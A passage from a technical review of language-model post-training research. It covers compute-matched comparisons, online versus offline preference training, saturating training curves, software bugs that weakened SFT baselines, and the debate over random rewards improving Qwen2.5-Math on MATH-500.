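The right budget to match depends on whether human judgments or processor hours are scarcer. Researchers can also match only part of the compute. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) compares standard GRPO with a version that reuses old answers, and matches the operations used for updates but not for sampling. This puts the new method at a disadvantage, because the comparison doesn't count the compute it saves by sampling less.

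### Online and offline training at equal drift

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared methods at equal drift rather than equal compute. Following *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), it measured drift as the KL divergence between the trained model and the SFT model it started from. A model that drifts further has more room to improve but also more room to exploit mistakes in its reward signal.

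To isolate the effect of sampling, they used the IPO loss for both online and offline training, so the two versions differed only in where their pairs came from. The language models had 770 million parameters. An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human judges, relabeling the training pairs and later scoring the results. A smaller preference model, trained on the relabeled pairs, judged the new answers during online training, so both versions ultimately relied on the same labels.

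The experiments used four datasets, covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena. On all four, online training generally had a higher win rate than offline training at the same KL divergence, and its best win rate was also higher. The gap between the best win rates was largest for summarization and helpfulness. Unequal tuning is an unlikely cause, because the researchers used one fixed configuration for the online version but searched over learning rates, betas and training lengths for the offline version. The fixed configuration did come from extensive earlier tuning, but only on summarization.

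#### Explanations they tested

Online training might do better only because it covers a wider range of answers. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and used the pairs as a fixed dataset. In the original order, this reproduces the online run, because the same starting model is trained on the same data in the same sequence. When they shuffled the pairs, most of the advantage disappeared, though a little shuffling did no harm. The model evidently needed to train on answers close to those it would write at that point. On Chatbot Arena, however, shuffled data gave results close to those of online training.

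Offline training on better answers didn't close the gap either. Pairs generated by the final online models produced only a slight improvement over the SFT model. Pairs worked better when at least one answer came from the SFT model, where training starts.

The offline models picked the preferred answer in the dataset 60% to 70% of the time, while the online models did no better than guessing but wrote better answers. The offline models' weaker writing therefore did not come from being worse at telling good answers from bad ones. Among offline models, accuracy had little correlation with writing quality. This may help explain why validation loss was such a poor guide in Mahadik and colleagues' tuning experiments.

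Tang and colleagues also replaced IPO with a loss that trains the model to imitate the better answer in each pair. Online training still did better than offline training, except on Chatbot Arena. But with this loss, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so a wider range of answers could explain the gap after all. The cause may depend on the loss.

The final experiments used language models with 3 and 11 billion parameters. The best offline results moved closer to the best online ones, but only slowly. These runs used smaller batches and fewer steps to save computation, so they are weaker evidence than the main experiments.

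#### Is equal drift fair?

Methods can drift different amounts from the starting model to achieve the same improvement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that reinforcement learning both improves and overoptimizes more slowly per unit of KL divergence than best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of several answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also notes that PPO drifts much further than best-of-N sampling. A method could therefore look wasteful because it changes the model in harmless ways. This is less of a concern for Tang and colleagues because they used the same loss for online and offline training, and online training's higher peak performance doesn't depend on how they measured drift.

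A comparison at a single level of drift can also mislead. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, win rates rose and then fell as the models drifted. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same pattern in DPO and related methods with the formula

R = d · (a − b · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. The two methods' peaks may come at different values of d, so researchers need the whole curve for each.

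#### Later replies

Later papers disagree about why online training outperforms offline training. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) attributes the gap to poor regularization. On this account, a fixed dataset doesn't properly penalize drift in the answers the model now writes, and the problem grows as the model moves away from the reference model. But *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* presents evidence that better regularization can't be the whole explanation, and favors the explanation that judging answers is simpler than writing them.

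The evidence that sampling itself helps looks stronger. *Humanline* (2025) summarizes earlier experiments in which an offline form of PPO performed only about as well as offline DPO.

### Training curves with a ceiling

Comparisons at a fixed budget show which method is ahead at one point in training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to predict which would be ahead later. They fitted the pass rate R after C GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) with the curve

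R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

The pass rate starts at R₀ and levels off at a ceiling, A. M is the number of GPU-hours at which the model has made half of its total gain. The exponent B controls how steep the curve is.

The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with checkable answers, using methods related to GRPO. Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems. The table shows the curves they fitted to four versions of their final recipe, ScaleRL.

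| Version | Ceiling | Midpoint, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Larger batches, 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Larger model, Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Longer answers and larger batches slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, so a researcher with a small budget would have rejected both. These gains were larger than the ceiling's margin of error, estimated from three repeated runs of the standard version at about 0.02.

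Other choices, including how to average the loss over tokens and how to normalize advantages, mostly affected speed. The choice of loss and the numerical precision of the model's last layer are harder to classify, because a component can raise the ceiling of one recipe and make almost no difference to another. When the researchers added higher precision to a basic recipe, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. But when they removed it from the finished recipe, the ceiling stayed within the margin of error, as it did when they replaced their preferred loss, CISPO, with the one from DAPO.

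The study also helps explain why CISPO failed in Li's benchmark. CISPO weights each token by how much its probability has changed since the model wrote it, up to a maximum. Khatri and colleagues set no minimum weight and found that maximums of 4, 5 and 8 worked about equally well, whereas Li kept the weights between 0.8 and 1.2. The models also differed in size, but the two studies used such different settings that their results don't really conflict.

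#### How well early results predicted later ones

Khatri and colleagues fitted curves to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of several runs and closely predicted the results up to 16,000 GPU-hours. For their largest run of the 8-billion-parameter model, they used the first 50,000 GPU-hours to predict the next 50,000. The saturating curve predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the run leveled off near 0.65. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, would have predicted a ceiling of 1.0.

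These predictions were easier than they seem from the number of hours. According to the fitted curves, the standard version had made 90% of its total gain by 8,000 hours and 97% by 16,000. The largest run went from 93% to 98%. Predicting the last few percent helps in planning a long run, but it doesn't show that researchers could have predicted the ceiling before the midpoint.

The method also works only for stable training, because a curve that always rises can't predict a collapse. A GRPO run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours as more of its answers hit the length limit.

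Follow-up papers from 2026 are more cautious about the ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that most training runs end long before the plateau. Over the observed range, a line that rises steadily with the logarithm of compute and has no ceiling also fitted very well. Predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) had enough data to fit the saturating curve at only one model size, 20 million parameters. The researchers had more success predicting the score at a fixed amount of compute, and that score depended closely on how well the model had done in pretraining.

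*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) uses the curve as a way to interpret results, not as a universal law. It lists loss design among the choices that mainly affect speed, although Khatri and colleagues found that loss design could also change the ceiling.

The curve may not suit preference training. A higher score is a real improvement when a program can check the answers, but further training against a learned reward model can lower the true win rate, as it did for Tang and colleagues.

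### When two curves cross

A simple example shows how two careful studies can reach opposite conclusions. Suppose two methods both start at a score of 40. The fast method has a ceiling of 60 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, and the slow method has a ceiling of 70 and a midpoint of 4,000. With an exponent of 1, their scores after C hours are

fast: 40 + 20 · C / (C + 1,000)

slow: 40 + 30 · C / (C + 4,000)

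The scores are equal when 20 · (C + 4,000) = 30 · (C + 1,000), which gives C = 5,000.

| GPU-hours | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| 1,000 | 50.0 | 46.0 |
| 2,000 | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| 4,000 | 56.0 | 55.0 |
| 5,000 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| 20,000 | 59.0 | 65.0 |

Two teams that use the same code, data and test can correctly report opposite results if they train for different lengths of time. For example, a fast method might beat a slow one by 4 points after 1,000 hours of training but lose to it by 6 after 20,000 hours.

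The team with the smaller budget has little chance of predicting the reversal, because the fast method's lead is still growing at 1,000 hours and peaks at about 1,070. Fitting curves wouldn't help much either. Up to 1,000 hours, the slow method's scores stay within about 0.2 points of a curve with a ceiling of 60 and a midpoint of 2,333, and a method with that curve would never overtake the fast one. Changing the seed alone often shifts a score by far more than 0.2 points, so the team would have trouble telling which curve the slow method follows.

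### What small experiments can tell us about large models

Most academic experiments use far less compute than large training runs. Li's entire benchmark took about 235 GPU-hours and cost about $705. Khatri and colleagues used 16,000 GPU-hours for each run that removed one component from their recipe, and they usually left the first 1,500 hours out of their curve fits because early results were less regular. The hours aren't directly comparable, since their model was larger than most of Li's and wrote much longer answers. Still, small studies probably cover only the early part of such curves.

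Rankings can also change with model size, as SimPO's did between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters in Li's benchmark. Settings that work well at one size can fail at another, so researchers need to retune each method before attributing a change in ranking to its loss function. Li advises developers to test methods at the size they plan to use.

Small experiments are more useful for testing explanations than for choosing the better method. When Tang and colleagues shuffled the online data, they changed only the order in which the model saw it, so the drop in performance is good evidence that order mattered for those models. Other researchers can check whether it also matters for larger ones. Small experiments can also reveal numerical errors and unstable settings with little compute. The fast method in the example is still the better choice for someone who will only ever train for 1,000 hours.

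To support claims about larger budgets, researchers can train with each method for several durations, each double the last, and repeat the comparison at more than one model size. In the example, the fast method's lead falls from 4 points at 1,000 hours to 3.3 at 2,000 and 1 at 4,000. Those two doublings would be enough to show that the lead is unlikely to last.

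## Re-runs and code audits that overturned published results

Researchers can match the data, settings and compute of two methods and still get a false result if the software contains an error. They usually discover the error only when someone re-runs the experiment or reads the code. In a 2026 dispute, two bugs had made a standard method look weak. In another dispute, which began in 2025, researchers have tested several explanations for a surprising gain and still disagree. Both disputes concern mathematics problems with answers that a program can check, so neither a learned reward model nor an LLM judge could have caused the conflicting results.

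### Methods that mix SFT and reinforcement learning

Developers usually train a reasoning model with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions, then with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. In 2025, several groups proposed mixing the two stages. They argued that reinforcement learning gets little from a hard problem when all of the model's answers are wrong, while SFT alone doesn't develop the model's own reasoning. LUFFY adds an expert's solution to the group of answers that GRPO compares. ReLIFT switches to SFT for problems the model can't solve, and SRFT combines both losses in every batch. Prefix-RFT has the model continue from the start of an expert's solution. HPT uses SFT when all of the model's attempts fail and GRPO otherwise. The groups reported better scores than they got from SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

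*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) reports two bugs in the software used for several of those SFT baselines.

#### The missing gradients

Training software updates a model using a gradient, which gives the direction to move each parameter to reduce the loss. A full batch of examples often doesn't fit in a graphics processor's memory, so the software splits it into micro-batches and adds up their gradients before making a single update. To save more memory, DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, can keep the optimizer (the component that makes the update) in the computer's main memory, but it then has to copy the gradients there.

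With this option switched on, DeepSpeed copied the gradients only after the first micro-batch. It kept adding up the later gradients on the graphics processor but never passed them to the optimizer, and it gave no error message. If it split a batch of 64 solutions into eight micro-batches, for example, only the first eight solutions contributed to the model's update.

DeepSpeed's *Fix gradient accumulation for Z2+offload* introduced the bug in September 2024 while correcting a different mistake in the same calculation. Someone described the new bug in a comment on that change, according to the notes to DeepSpeed's *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, but it stayed in the code until Limozin and colleagues submitted this second fix. A third change, DeepSpeed's *Fix ZeRO-1/2 CPU-offloaded gradient loss with multiple backward() per step*, repaired a related fault that had dropped every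 gradient except the last. It also added automated tests, including one that checks that the earlier fix still works.

The DeepSpeed bug distorted the comparisons because it affected the SFT baselines but not the mixed methods, which run on verl, a framework that doesn't use DeepSpeed. LUFFY's developers trained their SFT baseline with OpenRLHF, which uses DeepSpeed, and Prefix-RFT's developers reused LUFFY's baseline scores. A single bug could therefore make several new methods look better in papers from different groups.

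#### An average of averages

OpenRLHF also calculated the SFT loss incorrectly. The loss should be the average over all the solution tokens in a batch, but OpenRLHF averaged the loss within each mini-batch and then averaged the results.

| | Tokens | Average loss per token | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-batch 1 | 100 | 2.0 | 200 |
| Mini-batch 2 | 900 | 1.0 | 900 |
| Both together | 1,000 | 1.1 | 1,100 |

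Averaging the two mini-batch losses, 2.0 and 1.0, gives 1.5, but the correct loss, averaged over all tokens, is 1.1. Each token in the small mini-batch counts nine times as much as a token in the large one, so the model learns too much from short solutions.

Limozin and colleagues trace the formula to pretraining code. Pretraining software packs text so that every mini-batch has the same number of tokens, which makes the two averages equal. Solutions to mathematics problems vary in length, so the formula is wrong at almost every step of SFT. Early versions of verl had the same bug, which its developers fixed in November 2025.

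#### Repairing one bug at a time

To measure the bugs' effect, Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B on about 46,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They ran OpenRLHF with both bugs, with each fix alone and with both fixes, using three seeds for each setup. They also ran the same SFT in verl. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests and one general knowledge test.

| SFT software | Average score | Standard deviation |
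|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 | 0.8 |
| Loss averaging fixed | 49.1 | 0.9 |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4 | 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 | 0.2 |
| verl | 53.8 | 0.1 |

Fixing the optimizer added 5.1 points, about ten times the standard error of the difference. Fixing the loss added 0.8 points alone and 0.6 on top of the optimizer fix, and with three seeds either gain could be due to chance. The training curves are better evidence that the loss bug mattered. The loss bug made the loss vary more from step to step, while the optimizer bug shifted the average loss. The loss curve matched verl's only after both fixes.

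They tested each fix with and without the other, so the order of the fixes can't skew the measured effect of each one, as it could in Xu and colleagues' work on PPO.

#### From the baseline to the ranking

Fixing the software bugs raised the SFT baseline by almost six points. The evidence on whether SFT followed by reinforcement learning beats the mixed methods is less controlled. The table compares average scores on six mathematics tests and on three tests of science and general knowledge.

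| Method | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, corrected | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of reinforcement learning | 55.6 | 59.2 |
| SFT, then 500 steps of reinforcement learning | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| SRFT, as published | 53.2 | 62.5 |
| HPT, as published | 52.7 | 59.0 |
| Prefix-RFT, as published | 51.8 | 58.4 |
| LUFFY, as published | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| LUFFY, re-run | 46.3 | 58.0 |
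| ReLIFT, re-run | 48.8 | 56.2 |

In mathematics, the corrected two-stage pipeline scored 3.8 points higher than SRFT, the best competing method. SRFT still led in the other subjects.

Limozin and colleagues re-ran only LUFFY and ReLIFT, with one seed each, and both scored below their published results in mathematics. LUFFY scored 3.8 points lower, and ReLIFT scored 2.0 points lower on the five tests for which its developers gave scores. The cause could be chance, a mistake in reimplementing the methods or a stricter test. The two-stage pipeline's lead doesn't depend on these re-runs, because the pipeline also beats every published mathematics average in the table. If the new test is stricter, its true lead over those published results is larger than the table shows.

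SRFT's baseline was weak for a different reason. Its developers had run SFT with a larger batch than LUFFY's and a learning rate ten times lower. Limozin and colleagues found that SFT averaged 48.3 with those settings and 53.8 with LUFFY's on the six tests from the bug experiment, which cut SRFT's lead over SFT alone from 7.6 points to 2.1. The undertuning lowered SFT's average about as much as both bugs had.

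The 500-step version, which scored 57.0, also took more compute than LUFFY or ReLIFT. Limozin and colleagues estimate that the version with 50 steps of reinforcement learning needs 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, compared with 6.7 × 10¹⁹ for LUFFY and 8.8 × 10¹⁹ for ReLIFT. The same formula gives about 14.5 × 10¹⁹ for the 500-step version. The 50-step version's score of 55.6 is therefore the better one to use when comparing methods at limited compute, and it is still higher than the scores of all five mixed methods.

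The gap was much larger on Llama 3.1 8B, which has seen less mathematics in pretraining. On five mathematics tests, SFT alone averaged 33.9 and SFT followed by reinforcement learning averaged 43.7. The best mixed method, HPT, averaged 21.5, while LUFFY and ReLIFT averaged 14.4 and 15.6. The scores for HPT, SRFT and Prefix-RFT come from papers that used a simpler prompt, so comparisons with them are only approximate. The training rewards suggest that the mixed methods did worse because reinforcement learning had few correct answers to reward. Llama's reward started near zero with these methods, but at about 60% of the maximum when reinforcement learning followed SFT.

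Limozin and colleagues point out that a mixed method might still help if it started from a properly trained SFT model, which nobody has tested. They also couldn't confirm how the developers of ReLIFT and HPT had trained their SFT baselines, so the bugs may not explain those two results. The original teams do not seem to have posted a paper in reply.

### Random rewards on Qwen2.5

In *Spurious Rewards* (May 2025), Shao, Li and colleagues reported that a model could get much better at mathematics when coin flips decided which of its answers earned a reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Lambert, a co-author, gave the size of the gains in the Interconnects article *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*.

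| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 24.6 |
| The model's most common answer | 23.2 |
| An incorrect answer | 21.2 |
| Any answer in a box, the expected format | 19.8 |
| Chance | 15.8 |

In the current version of the paper, the gains are 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. Other models, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, often gained nothing from rewards of this kind.

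The finding cast doubt on much of the research on reinforcement learning for reasoning, because many groups tested new methods on Qwen2.5 and MATH-500. If random rewards can add 15 to 20 points with that model and benchmark, a new method that adds the same amount may not have taught the model anything.

In theory, random rewards should have no effect on average. When a coin flip decides the reward, GRPO is as likely to give an answer a positive weight as an equally large negative one, so the pushes toward and away from that answer cancel over many updates. A single run can still drift, but the rewards should not steer it toward better mathematics.

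#### Understated baselines

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu suspected that the starting scores were wrong. They checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, against official results and the standardized tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers reported far too low a score for the untrained model. For Qwen2.5-Math 7B on MATH-500, Graphcore Research's summary of the dispute, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, gives 49.4% in the original experiment and 64.3% under better test conditions.

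A gain of 21.4 points from a starting score of 49.4% gives 70.8%, only 6.5 points above the better baseline of 64.3%. The 15.8-point gain first announced would give 65.2%, less than a point above that baseline. With correct rewards, the model would gain 29.1 points and reach 78.5%, which is 14.2 points above the better baseline.

These subtractions assume that a better test would raise only the untrained model's score. If it also raised the trained model's score from 70.8% to 80%, the gain from random rewards would be 15.7 points. Researchers would have to run both models through the same improved test to find out, but Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers. They also acknowledge that some of the official scores come from prompts with worked examples, which the trained models didn't get. They reply that training should at least beat such examples, which don't require changing the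 model.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested part of this explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. They found that the official chat template substantially lowered the accuracy of the untrained Qwen2.5-Math 7B. Much of the apparent progress during training only brought the model back to the score it could already reach without the template.

The answer format can have a similar effect. In an example from *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), the untrained Qwen2.5 7B ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while a version trained with reinforcement learning ends with a boxed B. A program that looks only for a box would mark the first answer wrong and the second right. Rewarding any boxed answer had raised the MATH-500 score by 19.8 points, compared with 24.6 for rewarding correct answers, so much of the gain may have come from formatting habits like this.

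#### Bias in GRPO

Shao and colleagues blamed clipping, which GRPO shares with PPO. Clipping usually limits the change in a token's probability to 20%. Training stops raising a token's probability from 0.1 once it reaches 0.12, but a token at 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08 because probabilities can't exceed 1. The upper limit therefore restricts rare tokens but never the most common ones, which could strengthen the model's existing tendencies even when rewards are random.

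Qwen2.5-Math often writes solutions as computer code without running it, which helps it with mathematics. During training with random rewards, the share of solutions written this way rose from 65% to over 90%, and accuracy rose too. Other models don't do this or don't benefit from it. According to Interconnects, the results supported this explanation when the team switched clipping off.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math 7B on random rewards with different algorithms. Its accuracy stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, two methods without clipping, though both improved the model when the rewards were correct. With PPO and GRPO, random rewards changed the accuracy a lot, and GRPO raised it with one seed and lowered it with another.

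They then removed language from the problem. In their simplest test, an algorithm chooses between two options that pay equally well on average. REINFORCE favored neither option, but GRPO drifted toward the one it was more likely to choose at the start. This is good evidence that GRPO has a bias of the kind Shao and colleagues described, but it doesn't show that the bias is large enough to explain 15 points on MATH-500.

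Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute Shao and colleagues' report that accuracy rose with clipping but not without it. They repeated the training on Qwen2.5-Math 7B and found that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. In their runs, accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it.

They also calculated that the ordinary part of an update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than the runs without clipping, because the random parts of updates partly cancel over time, while a steady bias adds up. After n independent updates, the random part has grown by a factor of about √n and the bias by a factor of n, so a bias one-seventeenth as large would match the random part after about 17², or 289, updates.

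#### Strong models

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already strong. A version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps without clipping, before its training collapsed. It also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B did not improve similarly, and the 7B model made little progress when trained on harder problems.

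They explain this with a formula for the damage that random rewards do. If a group has G answers, of which c are correct, the expected damage is

c · (G − c) / G

"Damage" in the formula means the learning signal that correct rewards would have provided and random ones don't. With 16 answers, the damage is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so strong models should suffer less. But it is also 1.75 when only two are correct, so the formula predicts that very weak models suffer just as little. Random rewards give an average push toward correct answers of exactly zero for strong and weak models alike, so the formula can't explain why a strong model's scores go up, although it can explain why they fluctuate less.

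#### Test problems in the training data

Qwen2.5's training data may also have included MATH-500. Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each test problem and counted how often the models completed the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
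| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math gave the right answer to 53.6% of truncated MATH-500 problems, though it could hardly have worked them out with part of each question missing. On LiveMathBench, whose problems appeared after the model's release, it got 2% right.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested whether memorization explained the gains by training Qwen2.5-Math 7B on newly generated arithmetic. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. They conclude that random rewards only help Qwen2.5 retrieve what it has memorized.

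The model had almost certainly memorized much of MATH-500. But the new problems are long chains of arithmetic, whereas MATH-500 covers algebra, geometry and other subjects in ordinary language. Random rewards could have failed on the new problems because the model's useful habits don't help there, rather than because it hadn't memorized them. A cleaner test would use new competition problems similar to those in MATH-500. AIME 2025 comes close, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that the gains from random rewards largely vanished there too.

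In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) have since found large gains that memorized test problems can't explain. They used OLMo 2 7B because its developers released copies of the model from many points in its training. They ran reinforcement learning on each copy using artificial school-style problems, once with correct rewards and once with random ones.

Near the end of pretraining, the model's accuracy was 2.5%. Correct rewards raised it by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. Shortly after the start of mid-training, when developers add selected data for particular skills, its accuracy was 13.5%, and random rewards raised it by an average of 26.8 points. Most of that gain came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%.

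The effect varied widely across twelve copies of the model from mid-training. The average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three copies. Random drift alone might produce a positive average, because a model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but gain up to 86.5.

Mao and colleagues also trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training, on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later checkpoint gained more on average, 4.5 points versus 0.6 with one set of answers and 13.7 versus 2.9 with another. Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from the checkpoints themselves. Chen and colleagues' account can't explain this difference because it considers only how many answers are correct.

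In their last experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced every question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step. With random rewards, the best of 32 runs raised the model's score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no score went above 23%. A model can't learn arithmetic from meaningless questions, so training must have changed how it responds to the instruction. The researchers accept that this change may be superficial, such as a better way of choosing each next word.

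#### The fit between model and task

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, offer a broader explanation that also covers other odd results from 2025, such as large gains from training on a single problem. They used pass@k, a model's success rate within k tries, to measure how well the model already suited a task. Across several models and subjects, many of the odd results appeared only where pass@k was high before training. On harder tasks, the unusual methods taught the models little, while ordinary reinforcement learning still worked.

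This explanation fits most of the evidence. If a model can already solve a problem in some of its tries, it may only need training to use its better methods more often, and an inaccurate reward can sometimes provide that. Researchers can also check a prediction of this explanation before training.

Accuracy on a single try isn't a good substitute for pass@k. Mao and colleagues found two copies of OLMo 2 that both scored 3.5% on a single try. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one copy reached 8.5% and the best run from the other reached 55%.

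#### Which explanations survive

| Model | Test | Effect of random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | MATH-500 | Gain of 15.8 to 21.4 points over a low baseline |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | New arithmetic | Unstable, with no reliable gain |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | MATH-500 | No similar gain |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | MATH-500 | Little change, then a loss |
| Llama 8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | MATH-500 | Gain of 11.0 points before training collapsed |
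| OLMo 2 7B, from mid-training | New school-style problems | From a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8 |

The low baseline and the memorized problems are both well established for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, and together they make the original gain a poor measure of reasoning. Neither is enough to explain the other models' gains. Memorization can't explain OLMo 2's gains on artificial problems, but it might explain the gain of the Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, since Chen and colleagues say that both its base model and its teacher show signs of having seen MATH-500.

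The clipping explanation is still in dispute, because two teams switched clipping off for the same model and got opposite results. Oertell and colleagues' simple choice experiment shows that GRPO can be biased, but nobody has shown how much of the MATH-500 gain comes from this bias. *Checking the Checkers* also treats the question as open and notes that the studies differed in their prompts, clipping and models.

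The explanation based on the fit between model and task has the widest support, with evidence from Qwen, Llama and OLMo. Researchers can use it to judge where to expect strange results, but it doesn't explain what changes inside the model.

Shao and colleagues now say the gains do not reflect "genuine capability improvements". In the conference version of *Spurious Rewards*, they recommend testing new methods on several model families and including random rewards as a baseline. These checks take little extra work. If a new method gains 20 points on Qwen2.5-Math and random rewards gain 16 in the same setup, only the remaining four points are evidence for the method.

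### Different seeds, identical runs

Some bugs affect the margin of error instead of the score. Li trained models with several seeds for the oxRL benchmark and found that DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored exactly 51.18% every time. PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which sets the order of the training examples, uses seed 0 by default. Li's framework never changed that default, so runs with different seeds were identical.

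Such a bug makes results look perfectly reproducible. The measured variation between runs is zero, so even a tiny gap between two methods seems real. Li fixed the framework and reran five methods with three seeds each.

| Method | Original score | New average | Range of the new runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7% | 54.4% | 53.9% to 55.2% |
| IPO | 52.4% | 52.2% | 52.0% to 52.5% |
| KTO | 51.7% | 51.2% | 48.9% to 53.2% |
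| DPO | 51.2% | 49.1% | 48.2% to 49.6% |
| SimPO | 43.4% | 38.7% | 36.9% to 41.1% |

The order of the methods stayed the same, but KTO's runs varied by more than four points, so its place between IPO and DPO isn't certain. DPO and SimPO also scored higher originally than in any of their new runs. Seed 0 may have given both methods a favorable order of examples, or something else may have changed along with the fix. Li could check by running the repaired code with seed 0, which should give exactly 51.18% for DPO again if nothing else changed.

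Li's comparison of 20 preference losses needs a similar check. For 12 of the losses, training ended with exactly the same loss value for all five seeds, which Li attributes to the sampler. Yet accuracy varied between seeds for all 20 losses. Identical models should get identical scores on this test because the software always picks the most probable next token. Until someone explains the variation, the significance tests for those 12 losses are hard to interpret.

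### What makes a re-run decisive

Limozin and colleagues' re-run of the SFT baseline is the most convincing in either dispute. They got a low score from the suspect software, changed one piece of code at a time while keeping the model, data and settings fixed, and ended up with a score within 0.2 points of a separately written program's.

Reproducing the old number matters because otherwise an unnoticed difference could be causing the new result. The re-run of LUFFY did not reproduce the developers' reported score of 50.1, reaching only 46.3. The cause of the gap is unknown, so the lower score is weak evidence about LUFFY itself.

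Changing one thing at a time links the result to a cause. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues replaced MATH-500 with new arithmetic problems, they changed both the age and the type of the problems, so either change could explain why random rewards stopped working. Mao and colleagues avoided this by giving two copies of OLMo 2 the same answers and rewards.

The score after the repair should also match a target that doesn't depend on which side is right, because a higher score alone could come from a second mistake. The SFT score from verl was such a target, since it would have been the same whether or not SFT went on to outperform the other methods. Checking against an independent target avoids the experimenters' regress, in which a good result is the only evidence that the experiment worked.

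No re-run has yet met this standard for the effect of clipping on Qwen2.5-Math. Shao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues could start by exchanging code and reproducing each other's results with clipping on and off. They could then swap prompts, training data and the remaining settings one by one until their results agree, and look for the cause in the last thing they swapped.

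## What developers' adopted recipes show

Many developers of language models explain their choice of training method in a technical report. These reports are observational evidence, because each released model went through one recipe and nobody knows how it would have turned out with another. A choice is therefore most informative when the developer tested the alternatives first.

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how recipes have changed since InstructGPT. The table combines the survey's dates with details from the developers' reports.

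| Model | Date | Main stages after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | March 2022 | SFT, then PPO |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | SFT, then rounds of best-of-several sampling and PPO |
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Six rounds of SFT and DPO |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | SFT, length-normalized DPO, then PPO on checkable tasks |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | SFT, then GRPO |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | SFT and GRPO in alternation |
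| OLMo 3 | December 2025 | SFT, DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | Specialists trained with SFT and GRPO, then distillation into one model |

### From PPO to DPO

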